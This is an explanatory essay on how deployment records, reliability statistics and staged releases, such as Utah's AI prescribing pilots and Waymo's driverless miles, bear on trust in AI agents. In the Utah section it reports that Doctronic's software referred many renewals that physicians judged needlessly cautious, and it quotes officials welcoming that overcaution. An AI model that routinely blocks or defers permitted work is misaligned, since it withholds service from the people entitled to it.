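# How deployment history shapes users' trust in the reliability of AI agents

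## What do deployment history, reliability and trust mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or driving a car. Its deployment record is the evidence from real use of how much it did, under what conditions, and what went wrong. People use such records when deciding whether to give an agent a task and how closely to check the result. Most of the ideas for studying that decision come from two older fields. Reliability engineering studies how often and how badly machines fail, and human-factors psychology studies why people rely on machines too much or too little.

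Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy and proposes a payment, which a clerk must approve before any money moves. After 2,000 refunds, the retailer has to decide whether to let the agent pay without approval. The clerks corrected 30 proposals, and a later audit found 4 wrong payments that they had missed. Wrong payments therefore reached customers in only 0.2% of cases, but the agent's proposals were wrong in 34 cases, or 1.7%. Only the 1.7% rate helps the retailer estimate how often the agent would make wrong payments without the clerks.

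The refund file is a supervised record, meaning one made while a human could catch errors. It therefore shows how the human and the agent performed together. Many records are supervised. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, cites a study of agents in production in which most ran for only a handful of steps before a person intervened.

A record also needs to include exposure, the amount of use over which failures are counted. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that operators rarely write it down, so nobody can turn their failure counts into rates. Depending on the system, the right unit may be miles, task-hours or tool calls. They add that a claim of reliability means little without a definition of failure and a stated range of operating conditions. At the refund desk, the firm has to decide whether the agent has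 failed if it pays the right sum but skips the identity check. Its record on 2,000 returns of cheap clothing may also be poor evidence of how it would handle a disputed order for £900. Whether 2,000 is a large number depends on how rare and how serious the failure is.

Suppose a second retailer reads on the vendor's website that the agent got 99.8% of 2,000 refunds right. This retailer is a downstream user, meaning that it makes decisions about an agent based on a record of other people's use. It doesn't see the clerks or the mix of orders behind the figure.

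### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an agent can do at its best or on average, and most benchmarks measure it as the share of tasks solved. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the agent performs under real conditions, and how limited the harm is when it fails. Engineers define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents do not fit this definition yet, because the field has not agreed on what counts as failure, there is no fixed mix of demands to average over, and the software around agents keeps changing. For now, the paper uses four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

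Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when the same task comes round again. An inconsistent refund agent might approve a request on three attempts and deny the identical request on two others. For a single task, with p as the share of runs that succeed, Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as

(2p − 1)²

and then average over all tasks. A task solved 5 times in 10 has p = 0.5, so its consistency is (1 − 1)² = 0, the worst possible value. A task solved 9 times in 10 gives (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. A task failed 10 times in 10 scores a perfect 1, which looks odd until one thinks about running a refund desk. An agent that always fails on foreign-currency orders is manageable, since the firm can send those orders to a clerk. If it fails on a random tenth of everything, there is nothing to reroute.

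Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change: a database times out, dates arrive in a new format, or a customer phrases a familiar request in unfamiliar words. Predictability is how well people can use the agent's stated confidence to judge when it is likely to fail. It has two parts, whether the confidence matches the actual success rate (calibration) and whether it distinguishes likely successes from likely failures. An agent that attaches 70% confidence to every refund and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone pick out the wrong refunds. Safety here means only how often the agent breaks a rule and how severe the consequences are. The researchers exclude it from their overall reliability score, arguing that an average would hide a rare catastrophe.

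The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA supplied 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing and file handling. The other 26 tasks, which had verified answer keys, came from the airline section of τ-bench, a simulation of customer service that includes refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times. Further runs reworded the instructions, injected tool faults with a probability of 0.2 and altered data formats. The agents also rated their own confidence after finishing.

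Over those 24 months, accuracy climbed steadily, while overall reliability rose a little on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Among the dimensions of reliability, calibration and rule-following improved noticeably, but consistency hardly improved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

The apparent gap between gains in accuracy and gains in reliability depends partly on the scale. On the leaderboard of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks and has a reliability score of 0.69, while the most accurate solves 80.0% and scores 0.85. Reliability has less room to rise because it starts at 0.69. Between those two agents, the error rate falls by a factor of about four and the shortfall from a perfect reliability score falls by a factor of about two,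 so reliability still lags, but by less than the raw scores suggest. The study is also limited to two benchmarks, with one software scaffold for each, and relies on a language model to judge safety.

A more basic objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is true at 100% accuracy, but reply that agents are nowhere near that on realistic tasks. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the earlier preprint, puts the level at which unpredictable errors would stop mattering for high-stakes autonomous work at 99.9% to 99.999%. They concede that a straight-line projection would have agents fully reliable within three years, but they don't believe the projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

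The tracker's newest entries are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 is more reliable than its predecessor. Some evidence on later models comes from coding. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models five times on each of 100 software tasks written by working engineers. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, 67.3% and 63.7% with partial credit included, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit on all five runs. The researchers chose the tasks for their difficulty, so part of that shortfall reflects a lack of capability rather than inconsistency.

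An average score can hide changes from one run to the next. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran 50 tasks under identical conditions and found that between 18% and 46% of results changed, depending on the model. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the average score barely moved.

Some disappointments in use come from an agent's inability to do a task rather than from poor reliability. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports that the success rate of the five strongest models fell from 92.9% on clean tasks to 46.3% on versions that contained hazards. For all 13 models tested with repeated attempts, more of the loss came from tasks they could no longer solve on any attempt than from tasks they now solved only sometimes. A firm whose agent fails in this way therefore gains little from letting it try again.

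### How small error rates add up

An agent's task usually consists of many steps, and even a small error rate per step makes the chance of failure grow quickly with the length of the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the arithmetic. If each step succeeds with probability p, a task of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, a 10-step refund succeeds about 90% of the time, and a 50-step task about 61% of the time. Small improvements per step therefore make a large difference on long tasks. At 99.9% per step, the 50-step task succeeds about 95% of the time, and the task length at which success falls to one half rises from 69 steps to about 693.

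The formula assumes that steps are independent, that accuracy stays constant, and that the agent never repairs its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested the second assumption by having models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a supplied list, which requires no planning. Most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step, yet even the best one in that experiment fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the conversation history, accuracy on later steps fell, and it fell further with more planted errors. "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, did not show this effect.

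Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. The research organisation METR plots agents' success against the time a human would need for each task. Ord had proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human time. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, 2026) explains that he changed his mind after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data and found a falling rate for every model. If Hamilton is right, agents do better on very long tasks, and worse on short ones, than a constant rate would predict.

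Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that the METR curve cannot show whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task but higher for harder tasks. Agents then fail the hard tasks early, the successes at greater lengths come mostly from easy tasks, and the pooled curve bends as if the rate fell within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. Zhao's estimates from such runs do not clearly support a falling rate, and for some models they point to a rising one, though under assumptions that the data cannot test. The formula is best treated as a first approximation that could err in either direction. A refund log also mixes easy and hard cases, so a trend in it calls for the same caution.

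### Trust, reliance and adoption

After a few months, a clerk at the refund desk may stop reading the small payments before approving them. This is a change in reliance, meaning what the person does with the agent, such as delegating to it, accepting its output or leaving it unchecked. Trust is the person's expectation that the agent will do what is needed when the outcome is uncertain and matters. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review, makes this distinction by treating trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. It argues that whether trust leads to reliance also depends on workload, confidence in one's own skill, and the time and effort needed to engage the machine. The number of approvals is therefore a poor measure of trust, since a clerk with a long queue may approve payments without trusting the agent, and another may trust it fully but still check everything because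 the firm's rules demand it.

Adoption, by contrast, is a person's or organisation's decision to start using an agent or to use it more widely. The manager who makes that decision may never see an individual refund.

Calibrated trust matches the agent's actual reliability on the task at hand. Lee and See call an excess of trust overtrust and a shortfall distrust, and give examples of the harm each can do. In a case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In a case of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Trust also needs to be specific to the task. If a clerk trusts the agent equally with a £15 return and a disputed £900 order, that trust has low specificity, even if its average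 level is about right.

In Lee and See's account, people can base their trust in a machine on what they know about its performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including its past operation. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as they intended.

A deployment record is evidence about an agent's performance. If it includes the agent's steps as well as the outcomes, it also gives some evidence about process, since the retailer can see whether the agent checked the customer's identity before paying. It gives almost no evidence about purpose. For example, a record of 2,000 clothing refunds does not show that the maker designed the agent for insurance claims.

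According to Lee and See, trust that rests on a single basis can be volatile, and trust based only on reliable performance is more fragile than trust that also draws on an understanding of motives. A firm that knows nothing about an agent except its 2,000 good outcomes might lose confidence quickly after a few bad ones. The finding comes from research on trust between people, and Lee and See use it to explain why trust in automation has looked robust in some studies and fragile in others.

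## What does early deployment show that testing does not?

Before the refund agent deals with its first customer, the retailer can run it on thousands of sample requests. For some purposes this works better than live use, because testers can repeat the same request many times and a mistake costs nobody any money. They can also deliberately make conditions worse. Pan and colleagues describe accelerated testing, in which engineers make rare and severe failures appear sooner by raising the rate of use, injecting errors or hostile inputs, or changing the surroundings. But the people who write the sample requests can include only situations they know about or can imagine.

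### What real use adds

Early deployment shows the actual mix of tasks that users give an agent. Suppose a retailer's agent makes a wrong proposal on 0.5% of simple returns and 10% of disputed orders. Its overall error rate is 1.45% if disputes make up 10% of the test set, but 3.35% if they make up 30% of the real queue. The retailer could estimate the proportions from its clerks' old files, but customers who get an answer within seconds may start sending requests that they would never have queued for.

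Real customers also send inputs that no tester wrote, such as an email thread covering three orders, or a false claim from someone who has worked out what the agent accepts. When Utah began a trial in which an AI system renews prescriptions, one worry was that patients with substance use disorders might manipulate it to obtain drugs, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. The developer's logs usually hold the best evidence of unusual inputs because they can contain the exact messages and tool calls from many clients, so a trick that each of 40 retailers has seen once may appear there 40 times.

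Sessions in deployment can run much longer than test tasks. A customer may reply after three days, add a second order and ask the agent to reconsider its first decision. Sinha and colleagues found that many models make more mistakes once the conversation contains earlier ones, and a test that stops after one request would not show this. Some agents also keep memory and permissions between sessions, so an outdated note from March can affect a refund in June. An investigator needs the log of the whole sequence to find out where things went wrong, and the developer is most likely to have it.

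A wrong refund that would only lower a score in a test causes someone a real loss in deployment. Pan and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a legal case about an airline chatbot that gave a customer inaccurate information on bereavement fares. A developer's log of such a conversation might show only that the agent answered the question. The deploying firm's audit trail also includes the payment, the complaint and the cost of correcting the error.

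Finally, real use exposes failures that nobody thought to test for. Pan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for maintenance work that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Each component appears to have worked, so separate tests of the search tool and the model could both have passed.

A user's memory may be the first evidence of such a failure. The technician recalls that the instructions looked odd, although no error was logged. Memory can draw attention to a new kind of failure, but it is a poor basis for counting failures, because people remember the strange case and forget hundreds of ordinary ones. Similarly, when incident reports lack exposure figures, Pan and colleagues use them only to classify causes.

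### What distorts an early record

Early users tend to give a new agent the tasks they expect it to do well. Suppose the clerks at a refund desk give an agent a set of orders of which only 2% are disputed, and its error rate is 0.69%. When the manager later gives it the whole queue, where 30% of orders are disputed, its error rate rises nearly fivefold. The early rate was accurate only for the orders the clerks had chosen.

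Many failures go unnoticed. A customer will probably complain about receiving £10 too little but not about receiving £10 too much, so a count of complaints misses most overpayments. An audit of cases that looked fine can find some of them. Two checkers who work independently can also estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose the first finds 10 errors and the second finds 8, including 5 that the first also found. The second checker caught 5 of the first checker's 10, which suggests that the second catches about half of all errors. There would then be about 16 errors in total. Together the checkers found 13, so they missed about 3. This estimate is probably too low, because errors that are hard to spot tend to escape both people.

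Human supervisors also hide errors by preventing the harm that would have revealed them. The robotaxi company Waymo has tried to measure this effect. *Waymo public road safety performance data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona. Only 65,000 of those miles were driverless, according to VentureBeat's *Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 18 accidents over 20 months*. On the rest, a trained operator sat behind the wheel and could take over. When an operator did, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise and graded any simulated collision by what the car hit, how fast and at what angle.

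Waymo's later paper on 56.7 million driverless miles reports that the simulations indicated the human present had prevented 62% of crashes. With 18 actual collisions, that implies about 29 prevented ones, or 47 in all. The cars therefore had about 3 collisions per million miles with operators present, and the estimate without them is about 7.7. Both counts include minor contacts.

The 62% figure depends on Waymo's own simulations, because nobody can observe what a car would have done after its driver took the wheel, and those simulations include assumptions about how other road users would have reacted. The figure also applies to trained operators whose only job was to watch the road, and a clerk with a long queue might catch a much smaller share of an agent's mistakes. The retailer doesn't need a simulation, though. Each refund proposal is complete before the clerk sees it, so the retailer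 can count the wrong ones.

### Staged deployment in Utah

A developer can release an agent under close supervision and loosen the supervision as evidence comes in. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that how much an agent does without its user is a design decision, separate from its capability. They describe five roles for the user, from most to least involved: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

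Utah is loosening supervision of medical AI in stages. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which software prescribes acne medicine. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne, chooses among eight topical medicines, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it is sent. For the next 400, the software sends prescriptions without prior review, and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

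The state's conditions go beyond patient counts. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve each prescription at the start. The company can apply to move past this stage only if the physicians agreed with the software in at least 95% of cases and the software never missed a hard stop. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the software to block the request or pass it to a person. A severe adverse event returns the pilot to full physician review.

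In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the company tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot, but he still calls the first 100 patients critically important. While physicians approve every prescription in advance, their disagreements with the software show how often it would go wrong on its own, before any patient has used the wrong cream. However, 100 cases without an error can rule out only fairly common errors. Once physicians review prescriptions afterwards instead, the state also learns what happens when nobody steps in first, but a patient may use a wrong prescription for several days before a physician sees it.

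Monthly sampling is much weaker. If a new fault causes five wrong prescriptions and a physician checks a random tenth of all prescriptions, there is about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the physician sees none of the five. This is why it matters that the state also requires immediate review whenever someone reports harm or a clinical disagreement.

The pilot's record will also cover only a selected group of patients, because the software has to turn away minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. This protects them, but the pilot will produce no evidence about how well the software would treat them. Fadul hopes to include patients from the age of 13 one day.

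An earlier Utah pilot has published results. Software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, and so far a physician has reviewed each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Becker's Hospital Review reports that before the launch, Doctronic told regulators its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months of live use, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The 99.2% was therefore a poor guide to how often physicians would accept the software's refill recommendations. The lower figure doesn't mean that the software got worse in live use, because urgent care and refills are different tasks.

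In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and in 97% of all recommended renewals at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. This procedure could only raise the figure, because nobody checked the uncontested renewals again for new objections. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, makes a fairer comparison and reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with one another. It also describes the risk in the disputed cases as generally mild. However, the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

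An early record can also make an agent look less useful than it could be. Doctronic's software referred 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. These referrals made up about 9% of all cases, compared with about 6.5% in which a physician questioned a renewal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the software to approve more. The software would then renew some of the harder cases without referring them, and the 91% figure does not cover those cases.

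The state has also changed the rule for ending full review. The Doctronic agreement originally required 250 filled prescriptions in total, and it now requires 250 within each group of medicines. A long run of blood-pressure renewals therefore no longer counts as evidence about antidepressants.

All these figures assume that physicians examine each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a draft Utah law of 24 November 2026 would count a review as meaningful only if a licensed clinician assesses the system's output for the individual patient before the patient receives it. If a physician approved a batch of 250 cases at a glance, those approvals would provide almost no evidence that the system is reliable.

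### Limited release to selected organisations

A developer can also stage a release by restricting who may use the system. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

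Real use also showed that AI was finding software flaws faster than people were fixing them, a problem that a test of hacking skill would not measure. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, a November 2026 article in Infosecurity Magazine, cites the security firm VulnCheck's count from Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers.

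Selected organisations are unlikely to be typical users. A security team can recognise a false alarm that a small business might act on, and it uses the model for defence. Its experience is good evidence about expert defensive work but gives little idea of what novices or attackers would do with the same model.

### Why early trials may be too few

The first user of an agent bears the risk of finding out whether it works, and later users can share the knowledge. Suppose an agent is reliable with probability 0.4. A user gains 10 if it is reliable and loses 10 if it is not. The first user can expect

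0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2

and declines. But suppose that one trial would reveal the truth to everyone. Twenty later users could then adopt the agent only if it is reliable, so each could expect 0.4 × 10 = 4. Counting the first user's expected loss, the trial is worth 20 × 4 − 2 = 78 in total. It may still never happen, because the user who would bear the expected loss of 2 receives none of the 80.

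Real trials rarely reveal this much. Suppose that an unreliable agent looks fine in half of all first trials because the damage appears later. The chance of a clean trial is then 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and an agent that has one is reliable with probability 0.4/0.7, or about 57%. If all 20 later users adopt the agent after a clean trial and stay away otherwise, their expected gain is 20 × (0.4 × 10 − 0.3 × 10) = 20. The trial's total value falls from 78 to 18, so most of the value of going first depends on whether anyone notices the failures.

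Economists call this kind of problem strategic experimentation. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) model several players who divide their time between a safe option and a risky one of unknown quality, and who can all see one another's results. Each player is tempted to wait for the others to experiment, so the group experiments too little. But a player who experiments now may produce good news that encourages the others to try the risky option, which gives the first player more results to learn from. This encouragement reduces the shortfall but does not remove it.

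The players in that model see all of one another's results, whereas a retailer's audit trail normally stays inside the firm. This privacy removes the temptation to wait for other firms' results, but each firm must then learn the same lessons for itself.

Supervision can make the first trial more attractive. If a clerk catches enough mistakes to halve the loss from an unreliable agent, the first user's expected gain is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1, before paying the clerk. The trial can still reveal whether the agent is reliable, as long as someone records what the clerk corrected. A developer could instead pay the first user at least 2 to try the agent, or offer it to a firm large enough to use what it learns many times.

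This argument for more trials assumes that the first user bears the whole loss. Suppose instead that outsiders also lose 200 if the agent is unreliable. The first user's calculation doesn't change, but the trial's total value falls from 78 to 78 − 0.6 × 200 = −42. A payment that persuades the first user to go ahead would then leave people worse off overall.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that raises productivity but may cause serious harm, with society learning about the danger over time. In the model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later. Firms that do not bear all of the harm adopt it too quickly. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly.

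Gans (2024) replies, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn mainly by watching real use, waiting postpones the discovery as well as the harm, so earlier adoption generally becomes more attractive, especially if society can reverse it. The disagreement is therefore partly about facts that differ between agents. Further testing may reveal most of what matters about a refund agent's arithmetic, but it won't reveal how customers will try to cheat the agent. The retailer can stop using the agent in an afternoon and correct most wrong refunds, but a patient may not recover from a wrong prescription even if the state cancels the pilot the same day.

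In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until there is independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective.

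Full review can supply much of that evidence, since every disputed renewal helps show how often the software makes mistakes. But it cannot show whether pharmacists will question a doubtful renewal when they know no physician has seen it, or whether patients will report side effects to an app. The state can learn that only by letting some renewals through without prior approval, so it matters a great deal how large that first unsupervised group is and how quickly its renewals are checked afterward.

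## How long must a record be to show that an agent is reliable?

Suppose an agent handles n cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run becomes less likely as the failure rate rises, so a long one is evidence against a high rate. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject, called the 95% upper limit, solves

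(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The limit is therefore roughly 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

An agent that completes 100 cases, the length of the first stage of Utah's acne pilot, without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 3%. After 500 clean cases, the rate could still be 0.6%. A retailer that wants to show 99.9% reliability, meaning at most one failure in 1,000 refunds, needs 2,995 clean refunds.

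A failure raises the limit but doesn't make the record worthless. With one failure, the retailer must also count the runs in which exactly one case goes wrong, so the limit solves

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

and comes to about 4.7/n. The table gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate for records of different lengths.

| Cases | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
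| 100 | 2.95% | 4.66% | 6.16% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.95% | 1.25% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

With one failure, the retailer needs a total of 4,742 refunds to support 99.9% reliability, 1,747 more than with no failures. But it should fix the total in advance. Suppose it plans to stop at 2,995 refunds if there are no failures and continue to 4,742 if there is one. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and each further extension would raise that percentage.

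A firm that requires 2,995 refunds without a failure will also reject some good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the target rate, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in that many refunds.

### What earlier evidence adds

The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above the limit would have less than a 5% chance of a clean run. It is not the probability that the agent's failure rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the retailer had reason to believe before the record began. Bayesian statistics calculates that probability by starting from this earlier belief, called a prior, and updating it with the record.

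A common prior for a failure rate is the Beta distribution. Its two parameters, a and b, work like counts of failures and successes seen in advance. After k failures in n cases, a becomes a + k and b becomes b + n − k, so the estimated failure rate is (a + k)/(a + b + n). With a = b = 1 the prior is uniform, so every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start. After 500 clean refunds, the estimate is 1/502, or about 0.2%, and the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.6%, the same figure the rule of three gives.

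Under the uniform prior, the chance that the next m cases will be clean after n clean ones is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

If an agent has completed n tasks without a failure, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will complete the next n without a failure is barely more than one half. A retailer that has seen 500 clean refunds should therefore expect roughly even odds of at least one failure in the next 500. If one of the first 500 failed, the chance that the next 500 will be clean falls to about a quarter.

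*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the same result for running time. An observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a program run for some period without failure should give it a 50:50 chance of running as long again without failure. This causes little difficulty when the required reliability is modest, but the paper is concerned with requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. That requirement isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years at that rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Yet such an observer would have to watch the system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to give it a 50:50 chance of surviving another billion.

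Fixing faults doesn't remove the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system whose engineers tried to repair each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults tend to show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

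Earlier evidence can reduce the length of record needed. Suppose the retailer considers its tests of the refund agent to be worth 999 clean cases, which makes the prior Beta(1, 1000). After 500 clean refunds in real use, the chance that the next 500 are clean is 1500/2000, or 75%, instead of 50%. But most of that extra confidence comes from the retailer's opinion of its tests. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about a system that should run for a million hours but that engineers test for only a thousand. To conclude that the system will last a million hours, the engineers essentially have to believe it will before they start testing.

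A vendor's good track record is weaker evidence than it may appear. If all eight of a vendor's previous agents met their targets, the uniform prior gives the ninth a (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 90% chance of meeting its own. Even that figure depends on the new agent resembling the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

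### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Beta prior assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates, and few people could justify all of that detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements about the failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to autonomous vehicles. An assessor states a target failure rate ε, a confidence θ that the system already meets it, and a lower limit on the failure rate any real system could achieve. Infinitely many priors fit those statements, so the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the system after accounting for its record, and reports that confidence.

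For a clean record, the worst case puts probability θ on the target rate itself and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, the rate that the assessor hopes to rule out. The confidence that the true rate is at most p is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the retailer wants to be 95% confident that the refund agent fails at most once in 1,000 cases. The agent's development target was one failure in 10,000. If tests and design reviews make the retailer 90% confident that the agent meets this target, it needs to see about 830 refunds without a failure. If the retailer is only 10% confident, it needs about 5,710. Under the rule of three, it needs 2,995 regardless of how confident it was beforehand.

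The assessor can use the worst case without believing it, to check whether the conclusion would still hold under the least favourable belief that fits the evidence. But the method does not test whether 90% was a reasonable figure in the first place, and a vendor that wants a short trial has a motive to choose a high one.

High prior confidence also helps less after a failure. Zhao and colleagues consider a fleet that has had one fatality and must show a fatality rate below 4.12 per billion miles. This requires 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior, but 3.88 billion with the conservative method, even given 90% prior confidence that the true rate is far lower. If the cars were that safe, a fatality would have been very improbable, so under the worst-case prior it is strong evidence that they are not.

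How long a record must be also depends on how detailed the log is. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Whether the log distinguishes the two makes no difference while the record is clean, but it matters a great deal after a single failure. If the assessor knows the type of failure but can justify a minimum failure rate only for the two types combined, the conservative confidence drops to zero. No number of later clean cases restores it, because the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would almost never fail in that way. If the log records only "one failure", the assessor misses this problem and gets a finite, more optimistic answer about how long the record must be. Similarly, a refund log that counts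 errors without separating overpayments from wrongful refusals could make an agent look safer than the evidence warrants.

### How far a robotaxi would have to drive

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the clean-record formula to autonomous vehicles for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive

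ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Less serious events need much less driving because they are more common. A clean record of 3.9 million miles would be enough to match the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million would be enough for reported crashes.

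Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes longer. If their true fatality rate were 20% below the human rate, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. For a 20% lower injury rate, it would need 161 million miles.

Zhao and colleagues repeat the 275-million-mile calculation with their own method. They find that 69 million fatality-free miles are enough given 90% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million are needed given 10% prior confidence.

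The number of years in such estimates depends on the size of the fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2025) calls another RAND result, 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles, "just silly". Jones calculates that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover that distance in 14 years. This is a fair objection to the number of years, but it doesn't change the number of miles required. The objection also applies only to cars already in wide use, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what developers could prove before releasing them.

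### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The Safety Impact hub on Waymo's website reports that they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

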